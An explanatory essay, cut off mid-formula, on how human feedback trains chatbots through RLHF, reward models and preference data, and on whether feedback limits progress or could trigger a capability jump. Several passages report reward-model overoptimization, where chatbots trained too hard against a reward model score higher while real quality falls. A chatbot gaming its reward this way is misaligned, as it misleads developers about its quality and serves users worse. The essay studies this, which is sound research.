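# Human feedback as a bottleneck on conversational AI, and whether a feedback threshold could cause a sudden jump in capability

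## How chatbots learn from human feedback

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start as programs that continue text. Their developers turn them into assistants partly with human feedback, meaning any human judgement used in training. This can be an answer a person writes for the model to imitate, a choice between two answers, a rewrite of a faulty answer, a thumbs-up, or behaviour that shows whether a user was satisfied. The best-known way of using human feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a separate model to predict how highly people would rate an answer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly.

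Two claims about the pace of progress start from the fact that human judgements are slow and costly to collect. The bottleneck claim is that the quantity and quality of human feedback limit how fast conversational AI improves. The jump claim is that capability would rise suddenly once feedback passed some threshold, or once people's ordinary use of a system supplied the feedback that trains it.

The bottleneck claim and the jump claim could each be true without the other. Feedback could be the scarcest input and still improve chatbots steadily, with no jump at any amount. It could also matter little at today's amounts, with progress coming mostly from computing power and better methods, and still cause a jump at some far larger amount. The jump claim has no standard statement, and its premises come from several separate lines of work. Both claims depend on how a person's judgement changes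 a model's behaviour, and on how much of that process needs a person.

### Why predicting text is not enough

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. They adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text, where a token is a word or part of a word. To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Pretraining supplies most of what a chatbot can do, including its knowledge of grammar, facts and programming languages. But it doesn't specifically train the model to answer a question rather than continue the text in some other way.

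GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020, had exactly this trouble. Fortune (2022) gave the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, to which GPT-3 might well respond with more phrases of the same sort. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, printed similar cases. After a French instruction to write a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. After a question about what a list does in a short program, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. As continuations these are quite sensible, since pages of writing exercises contain more writing exercises and exam questions come with options. (The researchers picked the prompts to make their point, and GPT-3 did answer the programming question about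 half the time.)

GPT-3 often had the ability to carry out a request but did not use it by default. Users could get better responses by putting a few worked examples before their request, a technique called few-shot prompting. Training on human feedback teaches the model to use the ability without those examples.

### The kinds of feedback

A demonstration is an answer that a person writes from scratch. The model trains on it token by token, as it did on internet text, so a demonstration specifies one good answer completely. It contains no information about how much worse other answers would be. Demonstrations are also demanding to write, because the writer has to be able to do the task.

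A comparison records which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. This binary choice carries very little information, but people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a core reason why the method works. The preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, so a model can learn even from a choice between two wrong answers.

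An explicit rating is a score for a single answer, such as one to five stars or a thumbs-up. Users of a chat product can give one with a single tap. Ratings are hard to compare because people use scales differently, so one person may give four stars to an answer that another would give three. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on relative rankings and keep ratings as supplementary information.

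A correction is a person's rewrite of a faulty answer or explanation of what was wrong with it. Unlike a score, it can show where the fault is. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, a project at the chip maker NVIDIA, point out that a low mark for factual accuracy on an answer of several thousand words doesn't show where the mistakes are. Collecting corrections for the project took over 7,000 annotators. Three to five annotators per task wrote comments of 50 to 250 words on each answer, and separate annotators then edited answers in line with the comments. The science and coding tasks required a relevant degree or work experience. The resulting training sets held comments on 81,642 answers but edits of only 14,461. Early on, many editors ignored the comments and changed what they thought needed changing. Those edits tended to make answers shorter, probably because deleting text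 is less work than writing it.

Users also correct chatbots mid-conversation without being asked. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much these corrections help. They had a larger and a smaller model revise unsatisfactory answers from real conversations, once with the user's complaint and once without it. Without the complaint, the larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases and the smaller one in 26%. With it, the figures were 89% and 53%. A third model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The improvement itself looks solid, because complaints also helped when the experiment was repeated on deliberately corrupted answers, where the automatic judgments matched human ones well. There, the larger model rose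 from 86% to 96% and the smaller from 43% to 78%. These gains may not fully carry over to training, because the models were repairing an answer in front of them, which is easier than learning a lasting lesson, and because only about half of the complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should have been vegan is expressing a personal preference.

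Implicit feedback comes from things users do anyway, such as asking for a new answer, rephrasing the request, copying the text, or leaving. It takes no extra effort from users, but it is hard to interpret because people leave both when an answer has solved their problem and when it was useless. Sometimes a product's design removes the ambiguity. The image generator Midjourney shows several pictures for each request, so a user who picks one provides a comparison without being asked for it.

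Users often react to a chatbot's answers during a chat. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand, counting rephrased requests, complaints, requests for clarification and praise as feedback. They found feedback in 30 of 34 second messages from users in a collection of everyday chats, and in 43 of 74 in a collection from a site for comparing models. Praise was rare, and some of it came from users pleased that a model had complied with a request it should have refused. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes an automatic method that extracted more than 170,000 such reactions from chat records. However, Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they trained models on this kind of feedback.

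### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF usually begins with demonstrations. Developers fine-tune the pretrained model on them, which means continuing its training on this much smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. The model then answers questions instead of extending them, though often not very well.

Next, people compare answers. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt at once, which is quicker than judging pairs one by one. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gathered comparisons during live conversations. At each turn the worker saw two answers, picked the better one, and continued from there. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons.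 Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

These comparisons train the reward model, a language model whose last layer the developers replace so that it outputs a single number, the reward, in place of a next token. The link between numbers and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

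$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\right)}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w and y_l are two answers, r is the reward, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers y_w to y_l. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If one answer scores 3.2 and another 2.2, the difference is 1, and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73% of people would choose the first answer. It predicts an even split if the difference is 0, and 88% choosing the higher-scoring answer if the difference is 2.

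Training consists of finding rewards that fit the recorded choices. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\right)}}$$

where y_w is now the answer that the person actually preferred. In the example, a person who chose the higher-scoring answer adds a loss of 0.31, and a person who chose the other adds 1.31. If people really do split 73 to 27, the average loss is lowest when the rewards differ by 1. Disagreement among judges thus turns into a narrow gap between scores.

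A single reward scale also assumes some consistency in people's preferences. If answer A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A must score 2 points higher than C. No set of rewards can fit a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A reward also combines several things into one number, so it doesn't show why one answer won. *Lecture 8*, part of the teaching material for Lambert's textbook, lists these as helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's own culture and taste.

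Reward models predict people's preferences fairly well. Bai and colleagues found that when their reward model for helpfulness predicted how often people would prefer a response, the actual rate was close. In OpenAI's tests, reward models picked the preferred answer 72% of the time for contractors whose choices they had trained on and 70% for other contractors. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a reward model predicted a contractor's choices nearly as well as another contractor would have.

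### Training against the reward model

The method saves human time because a reward model can score answers that no person has read. In the optimization stage, the chatbot writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats on other prompts without human involvement.

There is a catch. The reward model learned from a limited set of answers, and its scores become unreliable for answers unlike those. If developers train too hard against it, they get overoptimization: the scores keep rising while true quality stalls or falls. The usual precaution is to charge the chatbot for moving away from its starting point, so that training maximizes

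$$E\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where E[r(x,y)] is the average reward, π is the chatbot in training, π₀ is its starting version, and β sets the size of the charge. D_KL is the KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved a model's answers from those of its starting version. To estimate it, one samples answers from the trained model, divides the probability that the trained model gives each answer by the probability that the starting version gives it, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. Before training it is zero. If every answer that the model now gives has become ten times as likely as before, the KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3.

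It is unclear how much the KL penalty helps. Bai and colleagues set β at 0.001 and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a point of reward, and they suspected that they could have left it out. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. Their experiments used a large reward model in place of human judges, because enough human labels would have cost too much. KL divergence has proved more useful as a measure than as a penalty. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence.

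A simpler way to use a reward model needs no further training of the chatbot. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n answers to the same prompt and the system shows only the one with the highest reward. This too shifts the answers that users see away from the starting version's, by a KL divergence of

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 1.8 for n = 16, the setting that Anthropic's researchers used most often, and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The logarithm makes the method expensive to push, since beyond the first few answers each extra unit of KL divergence needs nearly three times as many answers, and the operator pays for all of them on every request. Reinforcement learning pays its cost once, during training. It also uses up far more KL divergence than best-of-n does for the same improvement, so the measure cannot rank the two methods against each other. Researchers often use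 best-of-n to test a reward model on its own, as Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, did in a study that found RLHF to scale less efficiently than pretraining.

Some developers skip the reward model and use methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Hou and colleagues say such methods are popular among open-source developers because they are simple and stable. DPO removes a step of computation but still requires the comparisons.

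### InstructGPT and the human work behind it

InstructGPT, which OpenAI announced in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, made this procedure famous. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and applied the full sequence to GPT-3 at three sizes. The table shows how people spent their time.

| Stage | What people did | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Contractors wrote answers, and most of the prompts too | 12,725 |
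| Comparisons | Contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt | 33,207 |
| Optimization | No human judgement of answers; customers had supplied the prompts | 31,144 |
| Evaluation | Contractors judged the finished models | None |

The number of demonstrations somewhat overstates the effort, because the researchers built several training examples from some of the written instructions. The number of comparisons understates the number of pairs. At 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, the 33,207 rankings contain roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, though pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily and are less informative than the same number of separate judgements. The table also omits the hours the researchers spent screening contractors, writing instructions and answering questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

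Developers need to collect new comparisons as a model changes. Lambert stresses that comparisons are most useful when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative. Anthropic's researchers retrained their models on new comparisons roughly every week for about five weeks. To test whether newer comparisons helped, regardless of quantity, they trained two models on equal numbers of comparisons, one using only the earliest batch and the other using a mixture that included later batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. Lambert puts the price of a smaller commercial contract for comparisons, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, at about $500,000.

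Contractors preferred answers from the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, a model more than a hundred times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. The largest InstructGPT model needed only about 65 petaflop/s-days of training on top of GPT-3's 3,640 (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day). Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF was effective at making models more helpful to users, "more so than a 100x model size increase".

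The number of extra training examples does not explain the gain. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of academic language tasks, using about a million examples from each, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to both resulting models nearly 80% of the time. InstructGPT had been trained on only a few tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real customers, with human judgements attached. Academic tasks tend to have answers that a machine can check, whereas well over half of what OpenAI's customers wanted was open-ended writing and brainstorming.

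OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but has limited power to teach new ones, because it used less than 2% of the computing and data that went into pretraining. The few-shot result fits this account, since a good prompt closed part of the gap without further training. Bai and colleagues asked whether RLHF taught their own models new skills or narrowed them down to the better part of what they already did, and left the question open. Developers have since added judgements by AI models and automatic checks of correctness, and the share of human comparisons in the feedback used for the latest models is not public.

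InstructGPT's famous comparison was between a model trained on human feedback and one trained without any. It showed that the first few tens of thousands of human judgements were very valuable. It did not test how much a second batch of the same size would help, which limits what it can show about whether feedback is a bottleneck.

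## What it means for human feedback to be the bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input whose increase would speed progress most, while increasing the other inputs alone would achieve little. If a laboratory would gain a lot from more feedback but just as much from more computing power, feedback is valuable to it but is not the bottleneck.

An input can be expensive to produce without being a bottleneck. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimated that paying people to write the training text of 64 language models from 2016 to 2024 would have cost at least ten times as much as training the models. But developers seldom paid for that text, so this cost did little to slow them down.

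An input can also be necessary without being a bottleneck. Training a chatbot requires hard disks to store the text, but a laboratory that already has enough disks gains nothing from buying more.

A bottleneck limits the pace of progress, unlike a ceiling, which is a level of capability that no increase in any input would get past. A bottleneck eases when supply grows or when someone finds a way to manage with less. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay on whether data shortages could stop AI from speeding up its own development, gives an example from 2025. Progress that year would have been faster with more high-quality internet text, but new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept the overall pace up.

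### An example with numbers

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine, and a small one shows what the bottleneck claim requires. Suppose that a chatbot's capability Y depends on computing power C, text T and feedback F, in units chosen so that 100 of each is a balanced mix. A common formula is

$$Y = \left(\frac{C^{\rho} + T^{\rho} + F^{\rho}}{3}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The number ρ determines how easily one input can substitute for another. At ρ = 1 the inputs substitute perfectly, and Y is their ordinary average. At ρ = −1 they substitute poorly, and Y is their harmonic mean, which a single low value drags down. As ρ approaches 0, Y approaches the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three inputs' product. For example, a laboratory might have 100 units of computing power, 100 of text and only 10 of feedback.

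| How well the inputs substitute | Y at the start | Y with ten times the compute | Y with ten times the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 25 | 27 | 100 |
| Moderately (ρ near 0) | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| Perfectly (ρ = 1) | 70 | 370 | 100 |

Feedback is a bottleneck only when other inputs are poor substitutes for it. Then even unlimited computing power and text would not raise Y above 30 while feedback stayed at 10. With perfect substitution, the laboratory can make up for a shortage of feedback by buying computers. In the moderate case, it does equally well whether it buys computers or gets more feedback.

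The moderate case also shows that an input can be necessary without being a bottleneck. Without feedback, Y is zero both in this case and when the inputs substitute poorly, so InstructGPT's gain over GPT-3 fits both cases.

Which input is the bottleneck can also change over time. When the inputs substitute poorly, a first tenfold increase in feedback raises Y from 25 to 100, but a second raises it only to 143, because computing power and text have become the scarce inputs. So feedback may have been the bottleneck in 2022 and not in 2026, or the reverse. Real capability isn't a single number, though, and nobody has measured ρ for chatbots.

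### Quantity, quality and coverage

"More feedback" can mean several things. Forethought uses a breakdown of data shortages that it credits to Herbie Bradley:

- **Quantity:** the developer needs more data of a kind it already has.
- **Quality:** it needs data that teaches the same skills to a higher standard, such as experts' step-by-step solutions in place of average ones.
- **Coverage:** it needs data on knowledge or skills that its existing data lacks.

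Forethought's example of a coverage shortage is a dataset that contains finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

The same breakdown applies to comparisons. A developer with a million comparisons of casual English conversation has a large quantity of data. If its users start asking about Polish tax law, another million comparisons of the same kind will do little to improve the answers they get.

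Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, showed how much coverage can matter. They trained reward models on four public sets of comparisons and tested them on a benchmark covering several kinds of task. One dataset was best for chat at every size they tried, another for reasoning and a third for safety. In one case, a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons from the safety dataset beat one trained on 140,000 from Anthropic's. They concluded that a larger dataset is no better than a smaller one that is more relevant to the task.

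The quantity version of the bottleneck claim is easy to test, since a researcher can train on half the comparisons and compare the results. The coverage version is more plausible but harder to refute, because a chatbot will always lack feedback on some skill. To make a definite claim, a supporter has to name the skill and show that the missing feedback keeps the model from learning it.

### The argument and its first premise

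The case for a feedback bottleneck has four premises:

1. Human judgement defines what good conversation is.
2. Pretraining does not supply that judgement.
3. People supply it slowly and at high cost.
4. Nothing else can replace it.

If all four premises are true, a shortage of human judgement limits how much extra computing power and text can help, because they are poor substitutes for it. The last premise depends on how well AI judges and automatic checks perform, which is a large question in itself. Each of the other three can be false independently.

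Human judgement defines success for much of what chatbots do. There is no formula, for example, for a tactful letter of condolence. Lambert argues that developers need people's preferences because it is effectively impossible to capture complex human values directly in a single reward function.

The premise that human feedback is the bottleneck is strong for tone, taste and advice, but much weaker for mathematics and programming. Whether a sum is right doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and a program either passes its tests or doesn't. People still have to choose the problem and decide what counts as solving it, but they don't have to judge every attempt.

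### Whether pretraining already supplies the judgement

Text from the internet is full of human judgement, including reviews, arguments and votes. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their training, reports that Anthropic's researchers first trained their reward models on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using the communities' up-votes as the sign of preference. Pretraining therefore exposes a model to a great deal of judgement, but it doesn't make the model act on it. GPT-3, for example, tended to continue a request instead of answering it. The bottleneck claim depends on how much further feedback a developer needs to make a model act on the judgement it has seen.

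*LIMA* (2023) is the best-known evidence that the amount is small. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 prompts with responses, using no reward model or reinforcement learning. They took the examples mainly from question-and-answer forums and their own writing, choosing varied prompts but responses in a consistent, helpful style. On 300 test prompts, people rated the model's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

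The researchers explained this with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with users. If that is right, feedback is like the hard disks in that a developer needs it but soon has enough.

*LIMA*'s result is weaker than it first looks. The 1,000 responses were demonstrations that people had chosen or written with great care, so the experiment replaced quantity with quality but still relied on human judgement. People also preferred GPT-4's answer to the LIMA model's in 57% of cases.

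Later work also found that more examples keep helping on some tasks. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples and tested them on benchmarks with objective answers. Performance followed a power law in the number of examples, so each doubling brought a further, predictable improvement. Models also got better at using new knowledge to answer multi-step questions. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Two of the three worked at Scale AI, a company that sells training data, so they had an interest in this answer, though the pattern they measured is common in machine learning.

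The two studies are compatible if a model learns a helpful style from few examples but needs many more to improve its reasoning. That would weaken the bottleneck claim, because style depends most on human judgement yet seems to need little feedback. Reasoning benefits from many examples, but developers can often check the answers without human feedback. The claim is most plausible for work such as legal memos or medical advice, where the reasoning is long and only an expert can judge the result.

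### How much feedback people supply, and at what price

Meta has disclosed more than most developers about its supply of comparisons. For *Llama 2* (2023), it collected comparisons in 14 weekly batches. *Decoding Alignment* puts the total at about 1.4 million, or roughly 100,000 a week. Later batches were generally larger because Meta added annotators and they worked faster as they got used to the tasks. Paid annotators can evidently supply ordinary comparisons in large numbers.

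However, the comparisons became harder to make as the model improved. Annotators expressed fewer strong preferences and more often marked the two answers as nearly equal or said they were unsure. A developer in this position can collect twice as many comparisons but learn less than twice as much.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training for the next generation, each with new human preferences. Meta also got more out of each judgement by letting annotators rewrite the answer they had chosen, or tell the model how to improve it, which gave a ranking of three answers instead of two. *Decoding Alignment* notes that models generated most of Llama 3's data at this stage of training, and that Meta disclosed little about Llama 4.

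Prices vary widely with the kind of work. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a post in Lambert's newsletter, estimated that Llama 2's preference data would have cost about $25 million at market rates, or roughly $18 a comparison. In China, 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu, gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour in an application. Complete records of someone doing a task can fetch about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). When the founder of one profitable application company asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice, the friend said that selling the company's data would be a better business.

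Feedback also takes time to arrive. In Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* (2024), Lambert describes buying comparisons for a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Buyers had to reserve annotators for mathematics and programming weeks ahead. The first deliveries were used for calibration, so the team did not expect its model to improve until the fourth or fifth week. The team never got meaningful gains because it was new to RLHF and lacked the skill to use the data, but its contract obliged it to keep collecting.

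The market for such work has grown quickly. Vinn and Hu (2025) reported for Reuters that Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion in 2024, ahead of Scale AI's $870 million. Mercor, a younger competitor, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of the $614 million came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026 (PYMNTS, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*, 2026).

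Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* reported in December 2026 that Scale AI had cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves the leading laboratories. The cuts are weak evidence about overall demand, because several large customers had left after Meta bought nearly half of the company in 2025. Forbes still projected revenue above $1 billion for the year.

Laboratories are also buying different things than they did in 2022. *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* (Reuters, September 2026) describes a shift from simple labelling to harder material. At Snorkel, specialists in fields such as law and medicine design tasks and write rubrics, the lists of criteria for grading an answer, while AI does much of the quality control. The company also sells simulated environments where a model can practise. Its annualised revenue was over $350 million, up from about $20 million one year earlier.

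The premise that feedback is slow and costly is about half right. Laboratories can buy hundreds of thousands of ordinary comparisons within weeks. Expert feedback is more expensive and harder to arrange, and the growth of the companies that supply it suggests that laboratories want much more of it.

### Why high spending does not prove a bottleneck

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, compare the total 2024 revenue of the main data-labelling companies with the cost of the computing used to train six leading models of that year. The labelling revenue was about 3.1 times as large. It had also grown 88-fold in a year, while computing costs had grown 1.3-fold. They attribute much of the labelling growth to Mercor's rise from almost nothing and don't expect it to continue. They conclude that if the trends did continue, high-quality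 human data would be the bottleneck for AI progress.

Their comparison counts only the final training run of each model and leaves out failed runs, experiments and the cost of building data centres, which together make up most of what a laboratory spends on computing. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* put OpenAI's expected spending on training in 2025 at over $9 billion. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), citing the Financial Times, put OpenAI's total spending on research and development at about $19 billion. Surge and Scale together earned a little under $2 billion from all their customers in 2024, so human data is much the smaller expense on these wider figures.

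The revenue figures also include income from things other than chatbot feedback. The data company micro1 had revenue of about $450 million over 12 months, according to Business Today's *Meet Ali Ansari*. It pays doctors, lawyers and engineers to correct AI answers, but it also licenses companies' emails and pays people to film themselves doing housework to train robots.

Zhu and Kang add two case studies. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 training samples for its reinforcement learning. At $100 each, human labels for those samples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. The $100 is a guess at what a person would charge, and MiniMax did not publish what it paid. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which would cost about $60,000 at the same price. This second case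 is arguably evidence against a bottleneck, since 600 examples were enough to match much larger commercial models at the task.

Even with perfect accounts, high spending on feedback would show only that it is scarce, meaning that people will pay for more of it. A laboratory that spends sensibly buys each input until the last dollar spent on each brings the same return. In the moderate case of the production function, it would spend a third of its budget on feedback whatever the price, and more computing power would still help. A better sign of a bottleneck would be a rising price together with a rising share of the budget, because that happens when a buyer can't switch to something else. Human data may show this pattern, but the product has changed so much, from quick comparisons to specialists' rubrics, that its 2022 and 2026 prices are hardly comparable.

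Low spending on feedback also doesn't settle whether feedback was the bottleneck. Lambert wrote in 2024 that human data still cost little compared with computing, and that companies would buy chips instead of data whenever they could. If feedback was both cheap and the bottleneck, laboratories were missing an inexpensive way to improve their models. More likely, either buying more of the available feedback would not have helped much, or laboratories could not get or use the kind that would have.

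### Ten times the feedback or ten times the compute

A laboratory could test whether human feedback is the bottleneck by training one chatbot with ten times its present feedback and the same computing power, and another with ten times the computing power and the same feedback. Feedback is the bottleneck if the first chatbot is much better than the present one and the second is barely better.

The test has to measure inputs in units rather than dollars. Ten times Llama 2's comparisons would cost about $250 million at the old price, while ten times OpenAI's expected training budget for 2025 would cost $90 billion. The extra comparisons could easily be better value for money even if they improved the chatbot far less, but that wouldn't make feedback the bottleneck. The test must also specify which shortage it addresses, since collecting ten times as many comparisons on the same prompts is very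 different from getting ten times as many hours with tax lawyers.

Laboratories already run small, private tests of the value of feedback data. 虎嗅 reports that they now train models with and without a purchased dataset to see whether it was worth the money, and blacklist suppliers whose data is messy.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the clearest public evidence of a leading laboratory's priorities. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that it took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI had found that compute brought better returns in post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes RLHF, and would have used more there if it had had more time and more compute for experiments. Epoch does not cite a shortage of human feedback as a reason. However, the new post-training techniques were for reasoning models, which learn largely from problems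 with checkable answers. For mathematics and programming, ten times the compute therefore looks more useful than ten times the feedback. GPT-5 is much weaker evidence about advice, tact and expert writing, where the value of ten times the feedback depends on how quickly the returns to extra comparisons shrink.

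## How much improvement more comparisons buy

Researchers have measured how much extra comparisons help since 2020. In the simplest experiments, they train reward models on growing numbers of comparisons and count how often each model picks the answer a person preferred. Guessing would score 50%, and no reward model can score 100% because people often disagree about which answer is better.

### Accuracy gained per doubling

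Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8% (both presumably percentage points). Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons takes three doublings, so it added a little over 3 points. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work.

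WebGPT was a 2021 OpenAI system that answered questions using a web browser. Doubling the number of comparisons raised its reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 0.4%.

Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to the results for their comparisons of helpfulness:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

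Here P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm next to the formula, but elsewhere it gives log 64 as about 4.2, so the logarithm is natural. Ten times as many comparisons therefore add 0.015 × 2.30, or about 3.5 percentage points, and twice as many add about 1 point. With base-10 logarithms, the tenfold increase would add only 1.5 points.

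For a reward model with 52 billion parameters, the formula gives an accuracy of 68% with 8,000 comparisons, 71.5% with 80,000 and 75% with 800,000. Each tenfold increase adds 3.5 points. At the estimated price of Llama 2's comparisons, $18 each, the first increase costs about $1.3 million and the second about $13 million. The second increase is an extrapolation, because the formula comes from a dataset with just under 100,000 comparisons of helpfulness. The formula doesn't apply to all data. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models on the Reddit summaries, accuracy changed abruptly with model size and no simple trend fitted.

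| Material that people compared | Points gained by doubling the comparisons | Points gained by doubling the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts (2020) | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Answers researched on the web (2021) | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Helpful conversation (2022) | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points in all three studies, but the studies differed in how well a bigger reward model could make up for a lack of comparisons. For the Reddit summaries, doubling the model's size improved accuracy as much as tripling the comparisons. For Anthropic's conversations, it would have taken a model more than four times as large to match the gain from doubling the comparisons. Computing power could partly replace human judgement in every case, though at very different rates.

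The gain also depends on the dataset. Of the four public datasets that Shen and colleagues tested, the safety dataset gave the largest average gains, between 2.4% and 4.7% per doubling depending on the model. On every dataset, larger reward models gained less from a doubling than smaller ones. These gains were measured on new comparisons from the same dataset. On a general benchmark, more data often brought no improvement and sometimes lowered the score, so a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons from the safety dataset could score higher than one trained on 140,000 from Anthropic's.

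*WorldPM* (2025), a study from the team behind the Qwen models, found that more preference data improved some kinds of judgement but not others. Reward models got steadily better at spotting answers with deceptive features, and the larger models also got better at judging answers to questions of objective knowledge. Performance on subjective preferences showed no upward trend. This counts against the bottleneck claim, which is most plausible for tone and taste. But the subjective tests recorded the preferences of a limited number of people or AI judges, and general data may not predict the tastes of a few particular raters.

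### Why a more accurate judge can train a worse chatbot

Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is only a rough guide to how useful a reward model is in training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested this on creative writing. Their judges were language models that picked the better of two stories, some immediately and others after writing out their reasoning. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but chatbots trained against the quick judges reached higher peak quality in seven of eight matched settings.

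In one case, training raised the accuracy of a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters from 60% to 83%. A chatbot trained against the improved judge peaked at 803 points on a chess-style rating scale, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. A chatbot trained against the original judge finished at 542. So the better judge produced the better chatbot only if training stopped early enough. These ratings came from a larger model instead of human readers, and the two kinds of judge differed in their training method as well as in whether they reasoned, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

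The fall from 803 to 501 looks like overoptimization, which Stiennon and colleagues had already seen with human judges. They trained several summarizers against the same reward model, some harder than others, and asked their labellers to compare the results with summaries written by Reddit users. Light training improved the summaries, but harder training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences.

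Gao and colleagues found a formula for this rise and fall. For best-of-n selection, where the system shows the highest-scoring of n answers, the true reward R is

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

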